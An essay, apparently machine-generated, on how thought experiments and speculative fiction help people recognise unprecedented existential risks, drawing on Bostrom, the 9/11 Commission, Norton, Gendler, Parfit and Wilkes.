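# Thought experiments and speculative fiction in recognising new existential risks

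## Existential risks and why established risk assessment misses new ones

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence beyond human control. Humanity has never suffered such a disaster, so nobody can study past cases to learn what the first one would look like. Several of these dangers came to attention when a philosopher, a physicist or a novelist imagined a case and other people asked whether it could happen. Whether imagination is good at finding dangers is a separate question from whether it helps anyone judge how likely they are.

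The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people a danger threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, which means the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

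Bostrom also tied risk to what people know at the time. The builders of the first atomic bomb were somewhat worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew then, the outcome had some probability.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. He measured humanity's potential largely by its chance of becoming a "posthuman" society, in which technology has given people much greater abilities and much longer lives.

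A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that kills everyone. Bostrom's examples include nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid and a badly programmed superintelligence. In a crunch, people survive but never reach a posthuman future. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil that a second industrial revolution would need, or a world government might freeze progress for good, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A shriek is a very narrow and poor posthuman future, such as one in which the owners of the first superintelligence impose their own peculiar values on everyone else. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses nearly everything worth valuing, perhaps because evolution favours colonists who spend all their resources on sending out more colonists.

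Of Bostrom's classes, only bangs are extinction in the ordinary sense. The others depend on a judgement about which futures are worth having, and he concedes that identifying shrieks requires first deciding what is desirable. A reader who does not want posthumanity might see no disaster in a stable, contented society that never attains it.

Each class also has an entry called "something unforeseen". It comes last in the lists of crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how probable he thought they were, and he placed it seventh of eleven, above natural disease and asteroid impact. He argues that it would be foolish to feel confident that people have already thought of every serious risk, because future discoveries may well open new ways to destroy the world. He argues similarly about physics experiments. Even if every accident that physicists have proposed so far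 is impossible, they keep discovering strange phenomena, and those still undiscovered may include a more realistic way for an accident to happen. Including the entry is honest, but it gives nobody anything specific to watch for or prevent.

### The steps of risk assessment

Organisations that manage risk professionally follow a fairly uniform procedure. The International Organization for Standardization's risk management standard (ISO, 2018) divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Analysis means working out their nature, including their consequences and likelihood. Evaluation means comparing the results with criteria the organisation has already set and deciding whether to act. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, guidance for public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales,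 presents the same steps as questions: what can happen and why, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and whether that level of risk is tolerable.

Likelihood comes in only at analysis. A danger that nobody wrote down during identification therefore gets no probability at all, which is different from getting a low one. The effect on a total is easy to work out. One way to estimate humanity's chances, which Bostrom calls the direct way, is to give each possible disaster a probability, add these up and subtract the sum from one:

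chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Suppose a list contains five mutually exclusive disasters, each with a probability of 1 per cent. The estimated chance of avoiding disaster is then 95 per cent. If a sixth mutually exclusive disaster, missing from the list, has a probability of 4 per cent, the correct figure is 91 per cent, and studying the first five more carefully will not reveal the error. ISO describes risk assessment as iterative, so a later round can catch a risk that an earlier one missed, provided somebody has thought of it by then. It also warns that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, so assessors may identify a new danger but struggle to analyse it.

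Current official practice is not designed to identify new existential risks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a public list of 95 risks. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over the next five years and of a malicious act over the next two. For each risk they plan around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. Several new entries follow recent events. One on digital failure draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and one on cyber attacks against water infrastructure draws on past attacks. Artificial intelligence appears both as a chronic risk, which causes gradual harm and which officials assess by a separate method, and as something that can worsen sudden emergencies such as cyber attacks.

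This approach suits people who plan for floods and power cuts, but it works much less well for a danger that has never happened or may be decades away. The rule on extremes also excludes the outcomes that would make a risk existential. The register does include one unknown, "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Officials can give it a likelihood, 5 to 25 per cent, because pandemics have happened before.

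### Thought experiment, story, scenario and forecast

There are several ways to describe a danger that has not happened, and readers easily confuse them. In an invented example, the world's cereal crops come to depend on a single engineered bacterium in their roots, and the bacterium dies out.

A thought experiment is an imagined case reduced to the details that matter. Suppose, for example, that every cereal plant on Earth needs the same bacterium, that all copies of it are identical, and that one virus can kill them all. Every farmer who adopted the bacterium gained by doing so, and every field trial found it harmless. Reasoning alone is enough to refute the claim that whatever is safe in each field is safe for the world, because a trial in one field measures the harm to that field while all the others are still standing.

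Speculative fiction, which is set in a world whose technology, society or natural laws differ from ours, would show a crop failure through someone living through it. Such a story might read: "By the second week of June Marta could pull up the wheat with two fingers. The roots had gone the colour of tea. Her neighbour blamed the rain, and so did the man from the ministry on the radio. That evening she counted the sacks in the barn and then the people in the house."

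A scenario describes a sequence of possible events. For example, a company begins to sell the bacterium in 2031, and by 2038 most wheat, rice and maize depend on it. In 2040 a virus that kills the bacterium appears in one river valley and spreads across three continents in two seasons. Exporting countries stop selling grain, and stocks run out in the second winter.

A forecast gives a probability for a defined event by a defined date. For example, a forecast might give a 0.5 per cent chance that, before 2045, world cereal production will fall by more than 30 per cent in a single year because an engineered microbe has failed. In 2045, anyone could check whether this had happened.

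The dates and percentages are invented, like the bacterium. Only the forecast contains a probability, and readers who come away from the scenario or from Marta's barn with a sense of how likely the disaster is have supplied it themselves. Vivid detail makes this easy, which is one source of good-story bias, the habit of overrating dangers that make good stories. Bostrom separated imagining a disaster from judging its likelihood. He recommended the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as aids to imagining disasters that nobody has witnessed. He also thought the chance of extermination in a war with human-like robots, a favourite of the mass media, was extremely small.

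### Why institutions miss unprecedented dangers

Institutions learn about most hazards from experience. Engineers and regulators count fires, crashes and epidemics, estimate how often each occurs and adjust the rules after every bad year. Bostrom's central point about existential risks is that trial and error cannot work for them, because humanity could not recover from the first error. Counting still helps with some natural dangers, such as asteroids, because small ones strike more often than large ones and leave craters. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. Most of the serious existential risks, though, have no smaller versions that can be counted in this way.

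The long record of human survival is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. If life died out on 999 of every thousand Earth-like planets before observers evolved, observers on the remaining planet would still look back on an unbroken history of survival, and would be wrong to conclude that life on such planets is hardy. Bostrom concludes more generally that people should not infer resilience from their own existence. The philosopher of science Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, gives the record somewhat more weight. He thinks that roughly a hundred thousand years without extinction by a natural event makes it plausible, though open to correction, that the next hundred will be safe from such events too. On either view, the record provides no evidence about dangers that technology has only just made possible.

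Governments also divide the work by subject. In Britain the Cabinet Office names a lead department for each risk, and the UK Government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification Emergency Preparedness Response and Recovery* explains that this is usually the department that already holds the policy. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. A danger that falls outside every existing policy has no obvious lead department, so it may be nobody's job to put it on the list. More recently, the UK Government reported in an update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry that the Cabinet Office had drafted an operational plan for each catastrophic risk with the help of the lead departments. These plans assign responsibility for dangers that officials have already recognised. With existential risks, a similar problem arises between countries, because every country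 gains when one of them reduces such a risk, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others.

### The 9/11 Commission and the failure of imagination

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The official inquiry by the 9/11 Commission left an unusually full account of how a government handles a danger it has not met before, though the attacks were far from an existential disaster. The Commission concluded in 2004 that the attacks revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

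Several people had imagined the attack beforehand, so the 9/11 Commission's phrase "failure of imagination" is slightly misleading. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Officials came to no clear answer. Clarke later told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

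In August 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main ways al-Qaeda might seize an aircraft. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison. The analysts had identified the risk but analysed it wrongly, because they assumed that new hijackers would want what earlier ones had wanted.

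The Commission's remedy was to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It had a definite method in mind, one that American intelligence agencies had developed after the surprise at Pearl Harbor:

1. Think through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Work out what telltale signs would precede the most dangerous versions.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
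4. Set up defences, or at least an earlier warning.

The Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied these steps to aircraft. The Commission believed that if the Center's analysts had done so, they would soon have seen that al-Qaeda's main difficulty was finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing on him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warning system, which had not been set up to look for flight training.

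This is a persuasive account of how an imagined case can become something checkable, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have worked, and the Commission itself warned about the distortions of hindsight. Clarke testified that another warning about suicide hijacking would have been lost among tens of thousands of others, probably hundreds of thousands. An office that routinely imagines attacks will add to the number of warnings unless it also has some way of choosing among them. *Bureaucracy Imagination and US Domestic Security Policy* defends the idea but acknowledges a tension in it, because bureaucracies favour prescribed procedure over the experiment and invention that imagination involves. Horizon scanning, in which governments search regularly for early signs of change, is one attempt to combine the two.

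The hijackings were also easier to anticipate than a wholly new danger would be. Al-Qaeda and other groups had already used truck bombs and an explosive boat in suicide attacks, and the 9/11 Commission thought it a short step from those to aircraft. With a technology that nobody has built yet, people may have to guess even what the warning signs would be.

### Whether science rewards the right kind of search

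Currie doubts that researchers do better than officials at this, even though discovery is their job. He pictures the possible answers to a problem as a landscape and distinguishes two ways of exploring it. In a cold search, people work methodically through the answers close to what they already believe, while in a hot search they leap to distant ones. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, a cold searcher says 9, but a hot searcher might try 11, on the theory that the rule is 1 followed by the odd primes. Currie defines a person's creativity as proportional to how likely they are to attempt a solution far from their own prior expectations. A community's creativity is proportional to how likely its members are to cover a wide area between them. A community can therefore be creative even if every member is cautious, as long as they start from widely scattered places.

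Currie then argues that modern science funds cold searches. Reviewers who share a discipline's assumptions decide on grants and publications. Funders want stated goals and likely results, which makes open-ended exploration hard to fund. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a radical idea also risks the jobs of junior staff. Those jobs are scarce. According to a *Nature* editorial that Currie cites, only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Scientists also face what the philosopher Huw Price calls reputation traps, subjects so disreputable that a scientist loses standing merely by considering them with an open mind. Those who point out a possible catastrophe in their own field may also drive away funders and new researchers.

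Currie does not object to this for many problems, but he argues that existential risk is different. The events are unprecedented, and they involve systems whose parts interact too much to study separately. Researchers do not know which dangers belong on a list of existential risks. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given its particular obstacles to knowledge, and he judges science badly adapted to existential risk. His model for something better is palaeontology, where researchers also work with scraps of evidence about events they cannot repeat. He credits part of their success to speculation. They tell stories and build scenarios that connect hypotheses and often yield testable claims.

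Currie describes his case as informal. He does not measure how much less scientists explore than they otherwise would, and he calls his list of causes speculative. The philosopher Mike Schneider, in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020), objects to Currie's account of creativity. He argues that remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli cast doubt on its applicability. Rovelli complained in 2018 that theoretical physicists leap too often to arbitrary new ideas and give too little attention to what established theories already get right. If he is right, a field can make many such leaps, and so count as creative by Currie's definition, without functioning well.

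Currie partly concedes the point when he admits that his account does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. His best answer is probably that a physicist's bad guess wastes some years of work, and a false alarm about extinction may do the same, but a real danger that nobody thought of could lead to extinction. Even so, someone has to check the guesses, and a community that generates them at random will overwhelm its analysts, much as Clarke feared. Schneider concludes only that philosophers do not yet understand well how creativity, conservatism and the health of inquiry are related. Currie may still be right that pursuing strange dangers harms scientists' careers, but it does not follow that scientists would find more of the real dangers by making more speculative leaps.

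## How a thought experiment can reveal an overlooked danger

People who hear an imagined danger described may reasonably conclude that the world is less safe than they had supposed, even though nobody has observed anything new or been hurt. Philosophers of science have long argued about how this is possible. Their examples come mostly from physics, but their answers help to distinguish what an imagined case can prove from what someone still has to check.

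### Learning from a case that never happened

Galileo's argument about falling bodies is the standard example. Followers of Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If someone ties a musket ball to a cannon ball and drops the pair, the slower musket ball should hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannon ball, so it should fall faster. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) explains, this contradiction refutes the Aristotelian theory and makes the right answer, that all bodies fall at the same speed, look obvious. Galileo seems to have reached this answer without a physical experiment.

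Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *A Function for Thought Experiments* (1964) that such cases expose a misfit between people's concepts and nature. He used another of Galileo's examples, given here with modern numbers. One body falls straight down for 5 metres. Another starts at the same height and slides down a frictionless 30-degree slope 10 metres long. The falling body takes about 1 second. The sliding body takes about 1.4 seconds over the first 5 metres of the slope and about 0.6 seconds over the last 5. Aristotelians used a single idea of speed for both a whole journey and a moment within it, so they had grounds to call the sliding body either slower or faster than the falling one. Distinguishing average speed from instantaneous speed resolved the conflict.

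The old idea of speed would have worked in a world where everything moved at a constant rate, so it was not self-contradictory. It failed because bodies in this world accelerate, as everyone had seen. In Kuhn's words, a thought experiment can disclose "nature's failure to conform to a previously held set of expectations", and it can also suggest how to revise them. Some readers take him to mean that people learn about their concepts and only indirectly about the world, but Butković, in *What is the Function of Thought Experiments*, doubts that this reading fits what Kuhn wrote.

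The concept of safety can fail in the same way. Farmers can use "safe" for both a single field and the world's harvest as long as fields fail independently of one another. But if every cereal crop depends on the same engineered bacterium, all the fields could fail together, so a risk low enough to call one field safe may be too high for the world's harvest.

John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are "disguised, picturesque arguments". In his view, thinking cannot create knowledge of the world, but it can transform knowledge that people already have. Experience enters through the premises, which may be explicit, such as a law of physics, or so familiar that nobody states them. A thought experiment is therefore as good as its underlying argument, and it can fail through a false premise or a faulty inference.

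Norton tests theories of thought experiments on pairs that reach opposite conclusions, such as a pair about a helicopter rotor. A rotor's lift equals the mass of air it pushes down each second multiplied by the speed of that air. If an engineer doubles the rotor's radius and halves its rate of turning, twice the mass of air moves at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. If the doubling and halving continue without end, the result is an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still produces the original lift. But a motionless rotor of ordinary size produces no lift, however many times its size is doubled, so an infinitely large one should produce none either. Norton locates the error in the assumption that endless doubling leads to a physically possible rotor. In the limit there is no current of air, which lift requires.

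Imagined dangers also often push some quantity to an extreme. In the paperclip maximiser, for instance, a very capable AI system pursues one trivial goal without limit. Norton's diagnosis suggests that a critic should examine the extreme itself closely, because a relation that holds at every step towards it may not hold there.

He also gives a good example of why a vividly imagined scenario can still be impossible. He can picture an electric motor driving a generator that powers the motor, with a shiny brass meter showing electricity left over, but such a machine would violate conservation of energy.

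The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler disagreed with Norton in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998). She argued that reasoning about particular objects in an imagined setting can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. Logic allows an Aristotelian several ways to escape Galileo's contradiction, such as saying that two bodies tied together have no definite natural speed. But anyone who pictures two balls joined by string can see that this is not a credible claim about the world. On Gendler's account, readers make this judgement by drawing on expectations they already have about what would happen in that situation.

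Norton replies that plain arguments can also overturn a system of concepts, as Bertrand Russell's paradox did to early set theory. He also asks why anyone should trust the reader's answer if she reached it by something other than good reasoning. Camilleri (2014) builds on Gendler's work but takes a position between hers and Norton's. He thinks that an argument does emerge as someone works through the case, but that deciding which assumptions matter takes more than the ability to make valid inferences. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) contends that if Norton is right about what justification requires, logical form never really justifies a thought experiment.

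The dispute between Gendler and Norton matters less than it may seem to anyone looking for unfamiliar dangers. Gendler is more convincing on how people notice a danger, since they often know relevant facts that they have never put together. Norton's approach is more useful once someone has noticed one, because it involves writing the case out as premises and asking how anyone knows each of them.

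### Refuting a claim, isolating a cause and revising a concept

People use thought experiments about danger for at least three different purposes, and each needs different outside evidence.

The simplest way is to refute a reassuring generalisation. The generalisation rules something out as impossible, and the thought experiment describes a case of it happening. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this kind of case a "necessity refuter". One example is enough, and it need not be likely, but it must be possible in the sense that the generalisation denies. The story about the bacterium need only be coherent to refute the claim that safety in every field guarantees safety for the world. To refute the claim that no microbe could ever ruin all the world's cereals in one year, biologists would have to establish that such a microbe is physically possible.

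Someone who devises a thought experiment can also overlook a possibility. The Roman poet Lucretius tried to prove that space is infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at its edge. If the spear flies through, there is space beyond, and if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it. Lucretius assumed that a finite space must have an edge, but mathematicians later worked out how a space could be finite without one, as the circumference of a circle is.

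A second purpose is to isolate a cause by changing one feature of a case and keeping the rest fixed. Suppose the cereals depend on a hundred different bacteria instead of one, and no virus can kill more than a few of them. The world famine no longer happens, although all the bacteria are still engineered. The danger in this example therefore comes from uniformity, and a rule against genetic engineering would not prevent it if farmers all adopted the same natural strain. To learn whether real farming works this way, plant scientists would need to find out how similar the strains are, how far a virus could spread, and whether changing the number of strains would change something else that the story keeps fixed.

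Thought experiments can also show that a concept needs revising. Judith Thomson's case in the ethics of abortion asks readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. Most readers feel free to unplug him, though they accept that he has a right to life. The case distinguishes a right to life from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to technology design, where one widely used definition counts anyone affected by a system as a "stakeholder" whom designers should consider. Taken literally, this definition would give the owner of a for-profit prison a place in the design process. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to change the definition, provided their judgement is sound. If a concept is meant to identify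 real dangers, someone must also check that anything real fits it.

Ajmani and colleagues say that whoever devises a thought experiment picks a case that contains the relevant features, whether or not it is a likely future. The choice of a case is therefore no evidence that it is likely.

### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between that war and extinction was very much greater.

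Parfit's reason was the length of the future. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 1 per cent of people survive, they may rebuild and have descendants, but if nobody survives, that future is lost. He thought others should accept this too, not only utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness. Someone who cares about science, art or progress towards a just world would also lose nearly everything they hoped for.

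A simple count shows what the argument needs. Let N be the number of people alive now and F the number who would live later if civilisation continued. Assume that every life counts equally, that peace would secure the whole future, and that survivors of the war have a chance r of recovering fully and otherwise die out. The expected losses are then:

from peace to the 99 per cent war: 0.99N + (1 − r)F

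from the 99 per cent war to extinction: 0.01N + rF

The step to extinction is the greater loss when (2r − 1)F is more than 0.98N. If N is 8 billion and F is 1 trillion, r has to be above about 50.4 per cent. A larger future brings the threshold closer to 50 per cent but never below it. By this measure, Parfit is right by a very large margin if the survivors would almost certainly recover. He is wrong if they would probably die out, because the 99 per cent war would already have removed most of the expected future. His short description does not settle which is true. Researchers would need to study questions such as how much food is stored, whether farming could continue after a nuclear war and how small groups keep skills alive.

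The case also depends on moral premises. Someone who thinks that people who will never exist cannot be harmed may reject the count, and someone who expects the future to be miserable may want to subtract F instead of adding it. Parfit does establish that two disasters can differ in more than the number of people they kill. That distinction underlies the idea of existential risk, but it does not reveal any particular danger or show how likely war is.

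In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess about what most people think, using samples of the British public, the American public and British students, 2,507 people in all. In their main question the smaller catastrophe killed 80 per cent of humanity, not Parfit's 99. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction, and then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to the 80 per cent catastrophe or the one from there to extinction. In one sample, only about 23 per cent of those given the plain version chose the step to extinction. People thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left survivors.

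Other participants received versions with one feature changed. When the victims were zebras, about 44 per cent thought the step to extinction was worse. The share also rose when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and when the researchers prompted participants to consider long-term consequences. When extinction meant giving up a utopian future, most people agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people disagree with him largely because they focus on immediate death and suffering.

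This is good evidence that Parfit predicted people's reactions correctly, and decent evidence about why they react that way. The version without killing is especially informative because it keeps the loss of future generations but removes most of the horror that competes with it. The prompt is harder to interpret because it may have reminded people of something they would have cared about anyway, or hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. Whether Parfit was right about the ethics doesn't depend on these percentages.

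### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) treats it as luck that nuclear bombs are hard to make. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few groups other than governments could produce. Nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, such as passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

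Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, but the method for making a bomb would be simple enough to leak or be rediscovered. They might then try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electricity. In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a description of what could follow, in which societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, even from the scrap of ruined cities.

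Written out as Norton would want, the argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can make a weapon that destroys a city out of common materials.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it.
3. Governments cannot find and stop nearly all of them in advance.
4. People cannot reliably suppress the method once it is known.

Attacks then continue until society changes drastically or collapses. There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Even if only one person in ten million were willing to attack, that would be 800 people in a world of 8 billion. The third and fourth are plausible for societies like today's. The first is false, as Bostrom says, so the argument is not a prediction of nuclear disaster. It shows how much the world's survival has depended on the difficulty of making nuclear weapons, a physical fact that nobody chose. It also shows that humanity's survival of its inventions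 so far does not prove that its institutions can cope with whatever comes next.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have no good way of putting a ball back once they have drawn it.

From this he develops the concept of a vulnerable world, in which some level of technology almost certainly brings devastation by default. The default is what he calls the "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states have limited capacity to prevent crimes, the world has limited capacity to govern itself, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting to cause destruction. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation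 extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of that condition. On this view, danger depends on both the technology and the society that has it, so the glass-and-metal bomb would be much less dangerous in a world that could reliably stop every attacker.

Easy nuclear weapons are an example of one of the four types of vulnerability Bostrom describes, in which individuals or small groups can do enormous damage. In a second type, powerful states gain both the means and a strong incentive to cause mass destruction, perhaps because whoever strikes first is safe. In a third, very many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating, as it might be if the climate were far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is. In the fourth, a technology has a hidden flaw that destroys civilisation by accident before anyone understands it. An analyst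 can use these types to ask specific questions about a new technology, which is more useful than listing "something unforeseen" as a risk.

Devastation also has a lower threshold than existential risk. Bostrom defines it as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so even if the hypothesis is true, a further argument is needed to show that extinction or permanent collapse would follow.

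The urn metaphor is more persuasive than it should be. If every draw carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a black ball, the chance of drawing none is about 37 per cent after 100 draws and less than 1 per cent after 500, so disaster looks inevitable if people keep drawing. But this result depends on the assumption that the chance stays constant and above zero. If the urn contains no black balls, people can draw for ever. Researchers also choose what to work on, and one invention may protect against another. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper* also complains that the metaphor suggests more inevitability than the real situation has, but acknowledges that Bostrom does not say disaster is inevitable.

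Bostrom does not try very hard to prove the hypothesis true, and says that doing so is not a main purpose of the paper. Yet the remedies he considers include near-universal surveillance and much stronger global government, and he says that the strength of the reason for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true (quoted by a reader in the discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). That probability cannot be estimated from the easy bomb thought experiment alone. A government that adopted permanent surveillance on that basis would not know how strong its reason was, and would risk creating powers that lead to lasting tyranny.

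### Wilkes and the missing background

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes thought her colleagues relied far too much on strange cases. In *Real People* (1988) she urged them "to use science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy". Her main target was the debate on personal identity, in which Parfit and others imagined people who split in two like amoebas. She objected that such stories omit the background needed to judge them. People who divided would have different families, laws and ideas of responsibility, and Wilkes did not think anyone knows what they would say about someone who had split. She also held that a legitimate thought experiment must not break known laws of nature, because those laws are connected and changing one may change many other things the storyteller assumes are still in place.

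Her complaint has some force against Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons. If a current through metal and glass could set off a nuclear explosion, lightning might do it by accident, and nineteenth-century electricians would probably have discovered the effect long before Szilard. Chemistry and perhaps the Earth might also be different. Bostrom asks readers to change one fact about physics and keep the 1930s otherwise the same, and it is not clear that this is possible.

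The best defence of Bostrom's conclusion is that it does not depend on the physics. Norton points out that Einstein's imaginary lift could be made of wood, steel or brass, and nothing would change. Similarly, someone could replace Bostrom's bomb with an easily made pathogen and keep the rest of the argument. The new version would break no known law of nature, and biologists could investigate how realistic it was. Wilkes's suspicion is therefore justified only when a conclusion depends on the odd details of the original story.

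Parfit's case breaks no laws of nature, but it too leaves out background that matters. He does not say who the surviving 1 per cent are, where they live or whether they can grow food, all of which affect their chance of recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that missing detail is a reason to improve a thought experiment, not to abandon the method, and that only relevant details matter. It also rejects Wilkes's ban on breaking laws of nature. Physicists can learn something by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

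That reply works well when people know which respects are relevant. A physicist who imagines a different law of gravity can use equations to work out what else would change, but there are no such equations for how governments, markets and frightened people would respond to an unprecedented technology. The missing background may therefore include something that would prevent the disaster or make it worse. Wilkes's complaint is a good reason to treat the social part of an imagined danger as less certain than the technical part.

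### Philosophers and the order of cases

How someone judges even a well-described case can depend on what they have just read. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers in 2012 with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) describes three versions: the rescuer diverts the trolley with a switch, pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it, or pushes someone with a heavy backpack into its path. Philosophers who saw the drop or the push before the switch were more likely to judge the cases morally equivalent than those who saw the switch first.

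The order affected their principles too. Those who saw the drop or the push first were more likely to reject the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with a harmful side effect when the person does not intend the harm. The philosophers were as susceptible as laypeople, and a further study in 2015 found that neither expertise nor active reflection removed the effect. These results count against the idea that training makes judgements about imagined cases reliable, since philosophers have had more practice with trolley problems than most people.

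De Smedt and De Cruz, who think fiction's richer detail can help readers judge a case, suggest that sensitivity to context may be philosophically relevant and not just noise. Seeing the push case first may draw attention to a real similarity between the cases that the switch case hides, but this does not explain which order gives the better answer. Stephen Stich and Kevin Tobia reviewed evidence that philosophical intuitions vary between groups and respond to irrelevant factors. They accept that the problem is real but consider complete scepticism about intuitions much too strong a conclusion.

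Order effects also damage some uses of thought experiments more than others. The order in which a biologist reads stories might affect their opinion about whether a pathogen can spread through the air, but a laboratory test can check that opinion. Parfit's ranking is more vulnerable because it rests on a moral comparison that no laboratory can settle, and Schubert and colleagues found that people's answers to it shift considerably with the wording. A group that uses such cases to set priorities could at least give them to different members in different orders and check whether the order changes the answers.

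## What a story adds to a thought experiment

Readers of a thought experiment or a novel about a danger have to imagine events that have not happened. De Smedt and De Cruz argue that both forms use the same mental abilities, but that fiction adds detail, emotion and absorption in the story. If they are right, a story might help readers notice a danger that they would miss in a bare thought experiment.

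### Imagination, detail and absorption

Thought experiments and stories both draw on the ability to imagine the future, which depends on some of the same parts of the brain as memory. Patients with damage to one of these areas struggle to remember their own past and to imagine lying on a beach in a tropical bay. Thought experiments and stories also draw on counterfactual thinking, in which someone changes one link in a chain of events and works out what would follow. In daily life, people stay close to reality. They wonder what would have happened if they had bought a house five years ago, but seldom what would happen if planes fell upwards. Philosophers and novelists go much further. Hal Clement set *Mission of Gravity* (1954) on a planet with gravity 3 times the Earth's at the equator and 700 times at the poles, and worked out what creatures could live there.

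People usually imagine the near future in detail but invent little, and become more inventive but less detailed when they imagine the distant future. In one study, undergraduates who imagined the world in 50 years were more creative in a later design task than those who imagined it in five. De Smedt and De Cruz think speculative fiction offers both detail and invention. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974), soldiers fight far away for a few months while centuries pass on Earth. After each tour of duty, they find food prices, medicine, sexual customs and language less familiar. A philosopher could state the time difference in one sentence but would have little reason to consider food prices.

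Fiction also produces transportation, in which readers are so absorbed in a story that they feel part of the action. Absorbed readers care about the characters, and this can change what they notice. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, and philosophers ask whether she learns anything new when she first sees red. De Smedt and De Cruz remark that a normal first reaction would be to pity her.

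Stories may also make people less eager to settle a question quickly. In one experiment, people who had just read fiction were less likely to say they disliked uncertain situations than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty. This could help people identify risks, because those who are content with their list of dangers stop looking for more.

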